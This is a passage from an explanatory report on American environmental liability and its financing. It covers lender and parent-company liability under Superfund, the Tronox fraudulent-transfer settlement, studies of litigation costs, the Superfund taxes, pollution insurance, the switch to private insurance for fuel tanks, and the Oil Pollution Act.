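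Bellon used the 1996 law to test which effect is stronger. The law made the most difference in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where *Fleet Factors* had been binding. Bellon compared about 250 plants there with some 3,150 elsewhere between 1992 and 1999. After the law protected lenders, the kinds of on-site pollution that can lead to a Superfund cleanup rose by about 13 percent in the three states relative to the rest. Smokestack emissions, which Bellon treats as outside Superfund, did not change. If an economic boom in the South had caused the increase, both kinds of pollution should have risen. The increase was larger for firms that had heavy debts or were close to bankruptcy.

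A revised version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports that firms cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent. The 2021 version put the fall in one type of pollution control at 37 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The revision also finds that lenders at higher risk of liability offered worse loan terms. Pitchford was therefore right that liability makes credit more expensive, but here it seems to have made borrowers more careful, not less.

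Charging polluters more for loans may not be enough by itself to reduce pollution. *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks largely ignore pollution risk when they set interest rates, unless they are short of capital. When American banks became subject to regulators' stress tests, they began to charge polluters more, by as much as if the polluters' credit ratings had dropped one or two notches, but the borrowers' emissions did not fall. A bank that is liable for a cleanup has more reason to tie the price of a loan to how the borrower handles its waste.

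### Parent companies and *Bestfoods*

A shareholder can normally lose only what it paid for its shares, even if it is a parent company that owns the whole business. Superfund put this principle in doubt, because a parent that controls a subsidiary might count as an operator of the subsidiary's plant. Some appeals courts found parents liable on this basis more readily than others.

The Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that a subsidiary of a food company had once owned. The Court left two ways to hold a parent company liable. A judge can ignore the legal separation between the two companies ("pierce the corporate veil"), but normally only if the parent has abused that separation, for example to commit fraud. The parent is also liable as an operator if it ran the plant itself, and in particular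 if it managed waste disposal or made decisions about environmental compliance. Owning the subsidiary, choosing its directors and supervising its budget do not by themselves make the parent liable.

The second rule creates much the same problem as the case against Shell at Arvin. A parent company is usually safe from liability for its subsidiary's waste unless it takes charge of that waste.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how subsidiaries' toxic emissions changed after *Bestfoods*. The ruling gave parent companies new protection only in regions where the appeals court had previously found them liable more easily. Emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent more in those regions than in the rest of the country.

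The subsidiaries had cut back on pollution control. They had not increased production, and Akey and Appel found no sign that parents had moved work between plants. Sussman (2019), commenting on the study in *Discussion*, puts the fall in pollution control during production at 15 to 17 percent. The increase in emissions came from less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof argument would predict, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own cleanups needs its parent's money less.

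This is stronger evidence of deterrence than the studies of state liability laws, because the Supreme Court, unlike a state legislature, was not responding to a recent run of local spills. But the study measures emissions rather than contaminated sites, so it cannot show how much the extra pollution will cost to clean up. In both this study and Bellon's, plants appear to have produced about as much as before while taking fewer precautions.

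### Small firms in dangerous industries

A company can also protect its assets before any pollution happens by leaving dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets of its own. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the study behind the 20 percent estimate that Boyd cites. They compared industries by workers' exposure to hazards that cause disease years later, and found that the number of small firms had grown more in the hazardous industries.

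A general boom in small business cannot explain the result, because the comparison was between industries. Hazardous industries may still have attracted small firms for other reasons, such as cheaper equipment or a trend toward contracting out. Austin and Alberini's revised results also leave it doubtful that liability creates new small firms.

### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

Kerr-McGee was an oil company that had also run chemical plants, uranium mines and wood-treatment works. By the early 2000s it had a valuable oil and gas business and many contaminated sites. It moved the oil and gas assets to a new company, also called Kerr-McGee, and renamed the old company Tronox. Tronox kept a chemical business and decades of cleanup obligations, and became independent in 2006. A larger oil company, Anadarko, bought the new Kerr-McGee later that year. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009.

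Under fraudulent-transfer law, creditors can recover assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying its debts, or that it gave up for too little if this left it unable to pay. The federal government and a trust acting for Tronox's creditors sued Anadarko and Kerr-McGee on these grounds. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Anadarko settles legacy claims against Kerr-McGee for $5.15 billion* reports that in December 2013 a bankruptcy judge in New York found that Kerr-McGee had made the transfer to escape its debts, including environmental ones. The judge put the damages at between about $5.2 billion and $14.2 billion.

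The parties settled in April 2014 for $5.15 billion, at the bottom of that range. More than $4.4 billion of it was for cleanups and environmental claims, the largest payment for environmental cleanup in history, according to the Justice Department's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. A district court approved the deal that November, and it took effect in January 2015 (EPA, *Settlement Agreement in Anadarko Fraud Case Results in Billions for Environmental Cleanups*). The money arrived almost nine years after the spin-off and six years after the bankruptcy.

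The creditors were fortunate that Anadarko still had the oil and gas business and could afford to pay, and that Tronox had failed quickly. State laws usually give creditors about four years to challenge a transfer, so if Tronox had survived for several more years, they might have been too late. Harm from buried waste often appears long after that deadline.

A court also cannot undo a spin-off if the new company had enough assets at the start and nobody meant to cheat its creditors, even if the company later runs out of money. The settlement could pay for cleaning up contaminated water and soil, but it could not reverse any exposure that people near the sites had suffered during the case. Fraudulent-transfer law is even less useful against the small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins described, because a firm that never had much money has transferred nothing that a court could bring back.

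## Superfund's money: lawsuits, taxes and cleanups

Responsible parties and a federal trust fund pay for Superfund cleanups. The fund pays when no solvent party is left or when EPA cannot wait for one. Critics have long complained that the liability system enriches lawyers. Congress let the taxes that supplied the trust fund expire at the end of 1995 and did not vote to revive any of them until November 2021.

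### How much went to lawyers

In the early 1990s, many people in Washington believed Superfund was producing more litigation than cleanup, but they had little evidence either way. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a study by the research institute RAND, provided some by examining the spending of four insurers and five industrial firms, each with more than $20 billion in annual revenue. It defined transaction costs as whatever they spent on settling who should pay, mostly lawyers' fees, and counted the cost of investigating and cleaning up sites separately.

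Transaction costs made up 88 percent of what the insurers spent on these cases between 1986 and 1989. They made up only 19 percent of what the industrial firms spent at 49 sites on the National Priorities List between 1984 and 1989. People soon confused the two figures. When a newspaper columnist wrote that 80 percent of Superfund money went to lawyers, one of the study's co-authors replied that RAND had not found this, in a letter the Los Angeles Times printed under the heading *Gore's Views on the Environment*.

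The insurers' share was high partly because they were disputing whether they owed anything. State courts disagreed about whether old liability policies covered Superfund claims, and an insurer that won such a case had legal bills but no claim to pay. *Insurers' Pollution Claims Experience*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the insurers that responded to its survey spent about $158 million in 1989 on lawsuits over pollution coverage and claims against their policyholders. GAO's *Superfund Pollution Claims* (1992) found that 13 insurers paid out about $144 million on Superfund claims from 1987 to 1991. The surveys did not cover exactly the same companies or claims, but one year of lawsuits seems to have cost insurers about as much as five years of payments.

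The study's timing also raised the share of spending that went to transaction costs. Lawyers start work when EPA names the responsible parties, often years before contractors begin the expensive digging. On claims that the insurers had already closed, transaction costs were 69 percent of spending instead of 88. The Christian Science Monitor's *Costs of Superfund Lawsuits Stir Up Calls for Change* reports that only three of the industrial firms' 49 sites were finished, and that the share at those three was 7 percent. Three sites are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the early figures overstated the final share.

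RAND then studied smaller companies in *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (1993). Lloyd Dixon, Deborah Drezner and James Hammitt chose the 18 sites at random from 46 where they expected private firms to have spent substantial sums. They approached 251 firms, and 108 took part. By the end of 1991 these firms had spent $134 million, 21 percent of it on transaction costs. Their insurers had reimbursed only about 8 percent of that $134 million.

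Firms differed widely from the average. Seven firms accounted for 77 percent of the money, and they spent most of it on cleanup. Over half of the firms that had spent more than $1,000 had put more than 60 percent of it into transaction costs, mainly because their shares of the waste were small. A firm that owes $10,000 towards a cleanup may need almost as much legal advice as one that owes $1 million, so its legal fees can easily exceed its share of the cleanup costs.

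Large contributors were overrepresented in the sample from the 18 sites. After adjusting for this, Dixon and colleagues estimated the overall share at 32 percent, with a margin of error from 20 to 44 percent. The low response rate could also have biased the estimate in either direction, since some firms took part because they were angry about the programme's costs, while others refused because they were in bitter lawsuits.

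The share of spending that went to transaction costs fell as work progressed, from 51 percent before the first detailed study of a site to 20 percent after construction began. In *Fixing Superfund* (1994), Dixon combined the results for insurers and responsible parties. He estimated that transaction costs made up 36 percent, or about $4 billion, of the $11.3 billion the private sector had spent by 1991, and that their share would fall to between 23 and 31 percent once the cleanups were complete.

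With 36 percent of their spending going to disputes, private parties spent about 56 cents on disputes for every dollar of cleanup. That is high, but it is less than the dollar or more that Shavell reports is spent for every dollar reaching victims in ordinary accident cases. The comparison somewhat understates Superfund's dispute costs, because RAND counted all payments to the government as cleanup, including any that EPA spent on its own lawyers.

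### Settling with small parties

In principle, EPA could have prevented many of these disputes. Since 1986 the law has encouraged it to settle early with "de minimis" parties, which sent only a little waste to a site. A party that settles pays a fixed sum and is protected from lawsuits by the others. EPA can also propose how to divide the bill among all the parties. Van Cleve (1995), a former Justice Department official, complained in *Would the Superfund Response Cost Allocation Procedures Considered by the 103d Congress...* that EPA seldom used either power. It preferred to pursue a few parties and leave them to find and sue the rest, which kept costs to taxpayers down and shifted the legal bills to the parties.

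Large companies described much the same problem in GAO's *Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994). Of 367 corporations involved at Superfund sites, 71 percent had been in lawsuits with other companies over who should contribute. Legal costs typically made up about a third of their spending. The share was 46 percent for companies that had only been de minimis parties, and 28 percent for those with a major role at three or more sites. Companies also blamed poor records. They had good information about who had dumped what at only 170 of the 570 sites they gave details on.

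A 1994 reform bill, which Congress did not pass, would have paused most of these lawsuits while a neutral allocator proposed a share for each party. The trust fund would have paid the orphan shares, up to $300 million a year, to give solvent companies less reason to fight.

EPA adopted some of these ideas anyway. From the mid-1990s it settled with many more small contributors, and it began to write off some of its own costs in settlements to make up for orphan shares. In 2002 Congress exempted most parties that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste to a site before April 2001. These changes helped the companies whose legal costs were highest relative to their waste. But nobody seems to have repeated RAND's surveys since, so it is hard to tell how much the changes saved overall.

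EPA also makes more use of "special accounts", which hold settlement money for work at a particular site. By the end of September 2025, it had collected more than $8.8 billion in these accounts, plus $1.1 billion in interest, and had $3.7 billion left to spend, according to EPA's (2026) budget request for fiscal 2027. EPA can offer some of the money to a company that agrees to do more than its share of a cleanup, which gives that company a reason to start work before suing the other responsible companies. In fiscal 2025, EPA spent or committed $28.3 million from one of these accounts on uranium mines that Tronox had left behind on the Navajo Nation.

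Special accounts do little for sites with no one to sue. More than half of the sites on the National Priorities List have no special account money available, and EPA generally cannot move money from one site's account to another while work remains.

### The taxes that expired and came back

At sites without solvent parties, cleanup depends on the trust fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes the three taxes that used to supply most of its money. By the time they expired, oil refiners and importers of petroleum products were paying 9.7 cents a barrel, and chemical companies were paying between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals. A third tax, added in 1986, took 0.12 percent of corporate income above $2 million a year, whether or not the company handled anything hazardous. (Oil spills have a separate fund, with its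 own tax.)

The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. By the end of fiscal 2003, the fund had spent the remaining tax revenue, and ordinary taxpayers were providing most of its annual budget.

Cleanup slowed as well. GAO's *Trends in Federal Funding and Cleanup of EPA's Nonfederal National Priorities List Sites* (2015) reports that, after inflation, Superfund's annual appropriation dropped from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. Over the same period, the number of sites where EPA finished construction each year fell by 84 percent. Lack of money was clearly one cause, because construction projects at 49 sites were ready to start but had no funding. EPA had also finished many of the simpler sites by then, which probably contributed to the decline.

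Congress revived the chemical and petroleum taxes but not the corporate income tax. The chemical tax took effect again in July 2022 at double the old rates and will expire at the end of 2031. The petroleum tax took effect again in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation, and is permanent. Congress also gave the programme a single payment of $3.5 billion, which EPA used to clear the backlog.

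The taxes brought in much less than the government had expected. In *Superfund tax shortfall*, Bogardus and Borst (2024) report that the forecast for fiscal 2024 was $2.5 billion and that only about $1.2 billion was available. The Treasury later raised the second figure to $1.44 billion, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Forecasts have since become more accurate:

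| Fiscal year in which EPA could spend the money | Forecast | Actual receipts, collected the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.44 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 2026 | $1.59 billion | $1.61 billion |

Most of the 2024 shortfall was in the chemical tax, which the Treasury had expected to raise almost $1.7 billion. It raised only $760 million, even on the revised figures. The tax also applies to imported products made from the listed chemicals, and the 2021 law lowered the minimum share of a product's weight or value that those chemicals must make up from 50 percent to 20 percent. Importers therefore have to work out what went into each product, and the tax authorities had not finished writing the rules. A trade association suggested to Bogardus and Borst that some importers might have stopped bringing in certain products, though it knew of no member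 that had. The Treasury explained the shortfall by saying that forecasts for new taxes are often wrong.

Congress had already counted on the tax money when it cut Superfund's ordinary appropriation by $744.5 million, to $538 million, in fiscal 2024. EPA had expected the taxes to add to its budget, but about half of the $1.44 billion in tax money only replaced what Congress had cut. For fiscal 2027, the White House has asked for an appropriation of $290 million, with tax money paying for the entire long-term cleanup programme.

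Not everyone thinks Superfund is short of money. Susan Bodine, who ran EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that the agency was failing to spend what it already had. At the end of fiscal 2025 the fund held $5.3 billion that EPA had not yet committed, according to the budget appendix in the White House's *Environmental Protection Agency*. But about $3.7 billion of that was in special accounts, so EPA could not freely spend it on orphan sites.

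The petroleum tax may not last. In February 2026 Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey, both Republicans, reintroduced a bill to repeal it, as Borst (2026) reports in *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*. The tax provided $905 million of the $1.46 billion in tax money available in fiscal 2025, so repeal would remove well over half of that funding.

### What a tax can and cannot do

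The main advantage of an industry tax is that it can pay for orphan shares without making one company pay for another's waste. It moves the cost from the public, which paid most of the bill at Arvin, to companies in roughly the same line of business. It also lets EPA start urgent work before it knows whom to sue.

A tax on crude oil does not make companies more careful. Suppose two refineries each buy 10 million barrels of crude oil a year. At 16.4 cents a barrel, each pays $1.64 million, even if one has spent heavily on preventing leaks and the other has leaking tanks. The tax is like an insurance premium that is the same for safe and risky customers. It also hardly discourages refining, since 16.4 cents is a tiny part of the price of a barrel of oil.

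Supporters call these "polluter pays" taxes because the industries paying them are the ones likely to leave orphan sites behind. Opponents reply that a company owes the tax even if it hasn't polluted, and that a company with its own site to clean up pays twice. Both points are fair. The tax works more like compulsory insurance for an industry than a charge for pollution, and it makes most sense as an addition to liability, which still gives each company a reason to manage its own waste carefully.

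### What the money bought

Superfund began slowly. By the end of 1991 EPA had put 1,275 sites on the National Priorities List and finished work at 80. By 2024 it had finished construction at more than 1,200 sites, including most of the more than 450 it had removed from the list. The number of sites on the list, 1,343 in 2026, understates this progress because EPA adds new sites as it removes old ones. A site can also stay on the list for decades after construction ends, for example while pumps slowly clean the groundwater.

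Responsible parties have done most of the large cleanups. In the 1990s the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that they were carrying out 72 to 74 percent of detailed cleanup designs and construction projects, but only a quarter to a third of the smaller, more urgent cleanups. EPA valued their commitments at close to $1.4 billion in most years, about as much as its own annual spending on the programme. This is the strongest argument for accepting the legal costs. Without liability, Congress would have had to find that money each year, and it would not even renew the existing taxes.

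It is less clear whether the cleanups were worth their cost. Greenstone and Gallagher (2008), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, looked for the benefits in house prices. In 1982 EPA scored 690 sites for danger but planned to list only about 400, so it drew the line at a score of 28.5. Sites just below the line were much like those just above it, which made them a good comparison group. By 2000, house prices near the listed sites had risen hardly any more than prices near the others. Rents and population had not changed much either. The average cleanup cost $43 million, far more than the benefits measured in the housing market.

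Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013) reached a more favourable result in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?* They found that house values rose by about 15 percent after EPA cleaned up a site and removed it from the list, and by more for the cheapest houses.

The two studies measured different things. Greenstone and Gallagher used the median house price in a census tract, which usually holds several thousand people. If a cleanup helps only the few streets closest to a dump, the median house may be too far away to gain anything. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins used data on much smaller areas and looked at how prices changed across each tract, including the cheaper houses that tend to stand nearest the waste. They also measured the effect of a finished cleanup, while Greenstone and Gallagher measured the effect of being listed. EPA had not finished work at many of the listed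 sites by 2000. But the sites it finished first may have been the easiest, or in neighbourhoods that were already improving.

Even a large rise in local house values may not cover the cost of a cleanup. If 1,000 houses worth $120,000 each rise in value by 15 percent, the owners gain $18 million, less than half the cost of an average cleanup.

House prices also leave out any benefit that buyers do not know about. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), Currie, Greenstone and Moretti studied births in five large states between 1989 and 2003, comparing mothers who lived within 2 kilometres of a site with mothers who lived 2 to 5 kilometres away. Before cleanup, the closer group had a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects, and this extra risk disappeared afterwards. Birth defects are rare, so the number of children affected at any one site would be small. Few home buyers could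 have known about this risk, so even if it was real, it could have had almost no effect on house prices.

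## Insurers' exit from pollution risk and compulsory cover for fuel tanks

Until the early 1970s, an American company's ordinary liability insurance usually covered accidental pollution. By the late 1980s, insurers had excluded nearly all of it, just as federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks. Most states set up public funds to help these owners comply, but a few eventually left them to buy private insurance, which allowed economists to compare the two approaches.

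### Old policies and new claims

In 1966 insurers revised their standard general liability policy to cover any "occurrence". Call & Jensen's *The Absolute Pollution Exclusion* explains that this meant an accident, including exposure to harmful conditions, that caused injury or damage during the policy period and was neither expected nor intended by the policyholder.

Suppose solvent from a factory's drums began seeping into the groundwater in 1967 and nobody noticed until 1982. The factory could still claim on its 1967 policy, and perhaps on later policies if the damage continued, but the 1967 insurer could not raise the premium it had already charged.

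Superfund led to a great many such claims. *Cleaning Up the Environmental Liability Insurance Mess* (Abraham, 1993) describes companies that faced liability at dozens or even hundreds of sites and claimed on policies going back up to thirty years. They had usually bought cover in layers, so each year's cover might involve a dozen or more insurers. Insurers refused to pay, arguing that neither side had meant the policies to cover cleanups. Kenneth Abraham, a law professor who had sometimes consulted for policyholders, thought that fear of insolvency also influenced the insurers.

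The insurers had a fair point about price, since they could not have set premiums in 1967 to account for a law that Congress passed in 1980. But they had chosen to sell policies with no time limit on claims, and companies buy insurance partly to protect themselves against surprises.

### "Sudden and accidental"

Insurers had already tried to limit their exposure in the early 1970s by excluding pollution from the standard policy, except for discharges that were "sudden and accidental". The exception clearly covered a burst tank, but whether it covered a slow leak depended on what "sudden" meant. Insurers said it meant abrupt, while policyholders said it could simply mean unexpected, as it does in some dictionaries.

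By 1993, according to Abraham, courts in six states had decided that "sudden" meant unexpected and courts in five that it meant abrupt. He counted Florida among the six, but its supreme court then reversed itself in a case involving Dimmitt Chevrolet. The majority reasoned that if "sudden" meant only unexpected, it would add nothing to "accidental". The Law Gazette reports that the deciding vote came from Judge Grimes, who had changed sides. Grimes admitted having perhaps been subconsciously swayed by a preference for making insurers bear such losses instead of companies like Dimmitt. Most courts eventually settled on "abrupt", according to the entry *sudden and accidental* in IRMI's insurance reference work.

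The policies covered "damages", and courts also disagreed about whether that included the cost of a government-ordered cleanup. Under the same wording, it did in California but not in Maine. With so few clear rules, neither side could predict a trial's outcome well enough to agree on a settlement. In 2019, companies were still suing over policies from the 1970s and 1980s. CLM, a trade publication for claims professionals, cites an estimate that insurers paid about $700 million a year for environmental losses between 2014 and 2019.

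In 1986 the industry issued new standard policies that dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception from the pollution exclusion. Lawyers call the new version the absolute pollution exclusion, although it still leaves some pollution covered. NAIC's *Environmental Insurance* (2024), a guide by the association of state insurance regulators, gives smoke from an out-of-control fire and fumes from a faulty heating system as examples of what is still covered. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of “Absolutes”* (2018) argues from the policyholders' side that insurers told regulators in the 1980s the exclusion would apply only in limited circumstances, and that courts should hold them to that.

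### Abraham on what insurers can cover

The new exclusion arrived during a wider crisis in liability insurance. Premiums rose steeply across the United States in 1985 and 1986, and for months at a time some nurse-midwives and day-care centres could not buy cover at any price. In *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987), Abraham doubted that insurers had conspired to raise prices, because a cartel would have little reason to turn away customers who were willing to pay. Falling interest rates had reduced what insurers earned by investing premiums, but he estimated that this could justify increases of at most about 50 percent, even for claims that took six to eight years to pay. European reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had also cut back their American business in late 1984.

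Abraham thought the rest of the increase came from a loss of confidence. An insurer can cover expensive harm if it can estimate how often the harm will happen and how much it will cost. When it can't estimate these, it charges extra for the uncertainty or refuses to sell cover.

Superfund liability is unusually hard to estimate. If a plating shop sends its waste to a shared landfill, an insurer can inspect the shop, but the cost of a cleanup will also depend on how much waste other companies send there, how toxic it is and how far it spreads. Because liability is joint and several, the shop's share of the bill will depend on whether those companies can still pay. The insurer may not know who they are when it sets the premium. Courts or legislatures may later change the rules, and a court may read the policy more broadly than the insurer intended.

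Some courts and plaintiffs at the time wanted to apply Superfund's standards to personal injuries as well as cleanups. Abraham wrote that such liability was "very likely to be uninsurable". In Minnesota, where a state law had moved in that direction, the insurance industry announced a boycott, and the legislature nearly repealed parts of the law.

Abraham accepted that his explanation was hard to test, because nobody could observe how insurers made their decisions. Pollution law also cannot explain why midwives lost their cover. His argument fits pollution better, because insurers abandoned even the policies they had designed for it. London insurers had begun to develop cover for gradual pollution by 1976, and a few American insurers were selling it by 1980, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, a Cato Journal article. A timeline from the Casualty Actuarial Society,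 a professional body for insurance statisticians, shows more than 40 insurers offering pollution policies in the early 1980s and only one, AIG, by the middle of the decade.

### The specialised market

Insurers gradually began covering pollution again from the late 1980s under a different kind of contract, although Superfund liability was still strict, retroactive, and joint and several. The new site policies were generally claims-made, which left the long-term risk with the policyholder. An insurer had to predict only the claims that would arrive during the policy period, not every claim that might eventually result from that year's pollution.

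Early site policies were especially narrow. Environmental Expert's *The New Environmental Insurance Products* explains that they paid only if someone made a claim and the policyholder reported it to the insurer within the same policy period, usually one year. Unlike under a general liability policy, legal defence costs also came out of the policy limit, so a company with a $1 million policy and $300,000 in legal costs had only $700,000 left for the cleanup.

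Insurers are still selective about pollution risk. RT Specialty's *2026 Market Update* (2026), a report by an insurance broker, says that companies which have not investigated their sites struggle to get cover for pollution that started before the policy, or even for new gradual leaks. In 2025 some insurers removed gradual pollution from policies that combine site cover with general liability. EPA added two PFAS chemicals to the Superfund list in 2024, and many insurers exclude PFAS or cover them only up to a lower limit and after asking detailed questions.

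Coverage limits are small compared with the largest liabilities. Heft (2026) reports in *Snapshot* that a few insurers offer up to $50 million for site pollution. A company can buy more by combining insurers. A $50 million policy would pay for an average Superfund cleanup, but the Tronox settlement was about a hundred times larger.

Estimates of the market's size are too rough to show a trend. IRMI's *Pollution Legal Liability Market Update* put annual premiums at $2.8 billion in about 2007, NAIC put them at about $2 billion in 2021, and a sponsored trade feature, Insurance Business' *From benefit to requirement*, put them above $3 billion in 2025. The market seems sturdier than in the 1980s, though. When AIG stopped selling site pollution cover in 2016, other insurers took on its expiring policies, worth more than $1 billion in premiums, without difficulty, according to the broker USI (2018).

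### The fuel tank rules

Before 1990, most underground fuel tanks in the United States were made of bare steel, which rusts. A leaking tank can contaminate drinking water, and the cleanup can easily cost more than a small petrol station will ever earn, so many owners were judgment-proof.

In 1984 Congress told EPA to regulate the tanks, and EPA issued its main rules in 1988. Owners had to report leaks promptly and show they could pay for them, generally with at least $1 million of cover per leak. New tanks had to resist corrosion and have leak detection from the start. Owners of existing tanks had until 1993 to install leak detection and until 1998 to protect the tanks against corrosion.

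The payment requirement came when private insurance was scarce and expensive. Petrol retailers warned that many stations would close, and many states responded by creating funds that paid for cleanups and for damage to neighbours. An owner typically paid the fund $100 a year for each tank, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon supplied most of the money. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. The funds could in principle refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but an EPA official said they often paid anyway, because owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement and the sites still needed cleaning up.

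### Michigan's switch to private insurance

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan closed its fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan would have needed another $234 million, and its legislature voted in 1994 to stop the fund from accepting new claims. From July 1995, tank owners there had to find private cover.

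Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10 to 20 percent. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

These prices could make it worthwhile to replace a tank before it leaked. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacement cut the premium from as much as $1,380 to $284 per tank, so replacing them a year earlier saved the owner about $3,300. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year would cost about $2,700, mainly in interest. An owner in Michigan therefore gained by replacing the tanks early, while an owner in Illinois had a reason to wait because the state fund charged the same fee either way.

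The study compared leaks before and after the switch, leaving out 1995 itself. The rates below cover every site that had operated since 1986, including those that later closed.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
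| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners closed or upgraded old tanks to meet the federal standards. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculated that this extra drop meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

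That may overstate the effect, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 instead of 2.56. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan's extra improvement did not come from closing more stations. About half of it came from sites that stayed open throughout, where Michigan owners cut the number of tanks by 16 percent and Illinois owners cut almost none. The other half came from sites that eventually closed, which in Michigan had been more likely to leak than those that closed in Illinois.

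Yin and colleagues thought it unlikely that privately insured owners had made Michigan's results look better by hiding leaks to avoid higher premiums. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of tanks in Michigan and Illinois each year, the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and owners had to have the ground tested when they removed a tank. Owners might also have hurried to report old leaks before the Michigan fund closed, but the result does not depend on any single year. The study had no direct records of what owners spent on maintenance or better equipment, and it covers only one state's switch to private insurance. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues urged researchers to repeat the comparison there.

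### Why the premium mattered

All three states were under the same federal mandate, and nearly all owners complied with it, so the mandate alone cannot explain why Michigan improved more. Michigan differed in that an owner's costs now depended on the condition of the tanks. Owners responded to the insurers' terms, but because private insurers also refused some tanks, the study cannot separate the effect of prices from that of refusals. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work even when small firms' bankruptcies make fines ineffective or when firms ignore safety mandates.

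Tanks are also much easier to insure than shared landfills. The three states alone had about 236,000 tanks on record, so insurers could learn how often each type leaked. A tank's age and material predict leaks well, and an inspector can check both. The average cleanup cost $125,000, far below the $1 million minimum cover. A station's leaks depend little on what other companies do.

Even so, regulation helped to make tanks insurable. In the early years insurers often turned down tanks that did not meet the federal technical standards, including old ones that the law still allowed. As owners replaced or upgraded those tanks, more owners could get cover. Regulators also have to check that the insurance meets their requirements, and RT Specialty reports that some regulators, mostly at state level, have recently rejected types of tank policy they used to accept.

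Eight state funds were insolvent in 2007, with $2 billion in unpaid obligations, but more than 30 states were still running funds when the Michigan study appeared in 2011. Closing a fund is politically difficult because the owners of the oldest tanks gain most from a flat fee and would face the largest cost increases.

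## The Oil Pollution Act: Exxon Valdez to Deepwater Horizon

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the cleanup, far more than federal law could have made most shipowners pay. Superfund excludes petroleum, and the Clean Water Act normally capped a tanker owner's liability at $150 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), or $15 million for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons. In August 1990 Congress replaced these rules with the Oil Pollution Act, which combined strict liability with compulsory financial assurance, a trust fund and new rules on how to build tankers.

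### What the Act requires

The owner or operator of a ship, or the company that holds the lease for an offshore well, is strictly liable for the cost of removing the oil it spills and for damages. The damages include harm to natural resources, damaged property, lost tax revenue and lost profits. Fishermen and hotel owners can recover lost profits even if the oil did not damage their own property, which older maritime law usually did not allow. States can add liability without any limit.

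Congress capped liability under the Act. For a large tanker, the 1990 cap was $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million, and it covered cleanup and damages together. A tanker of 100,000 gross tons would therefore owe up to $120 million. The company responsible for an offshore well had to pay the whole cost of cleanup, plus up to $75 million in damages.

The cap does not apply if the responsible party, its employees or its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. A responsible party also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the cleanup. Serious accidents often involve a broken rule, so shipowners did not expect the cap to protect them.

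Suppose a spill from an offshore well costs $300 million to clean up and does $500 million of damage. Under the 1990 cap, a careful company would pay $375 million, and a company whose contractor had caused the spill by breaking a safety rule would pay $800 million. The difference gives the company some of the extra incentive that Shavell found in negligence rules, because it doesn't have to pay for damage above the cap if it takes proper care.

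The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers the other $425 million in the careful company's case. It also pays when nobody can identify the polluter or the polluter cannot pay. An industry tax on oil provided most of its money.

Ships over 300 gross tons need a Certificate of Financial Responsibility from the Coast Guard before entering an American port. To get one, an owner must show that it can pay up to the liability cap, either from its own assets or through a guarantor whom claimants can sue directly. While drilling, a floating rig needs the same cover as a tanker, according to the Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996). Companies with offshore wells must provide separate evidence to the Interior Department that they can pay.

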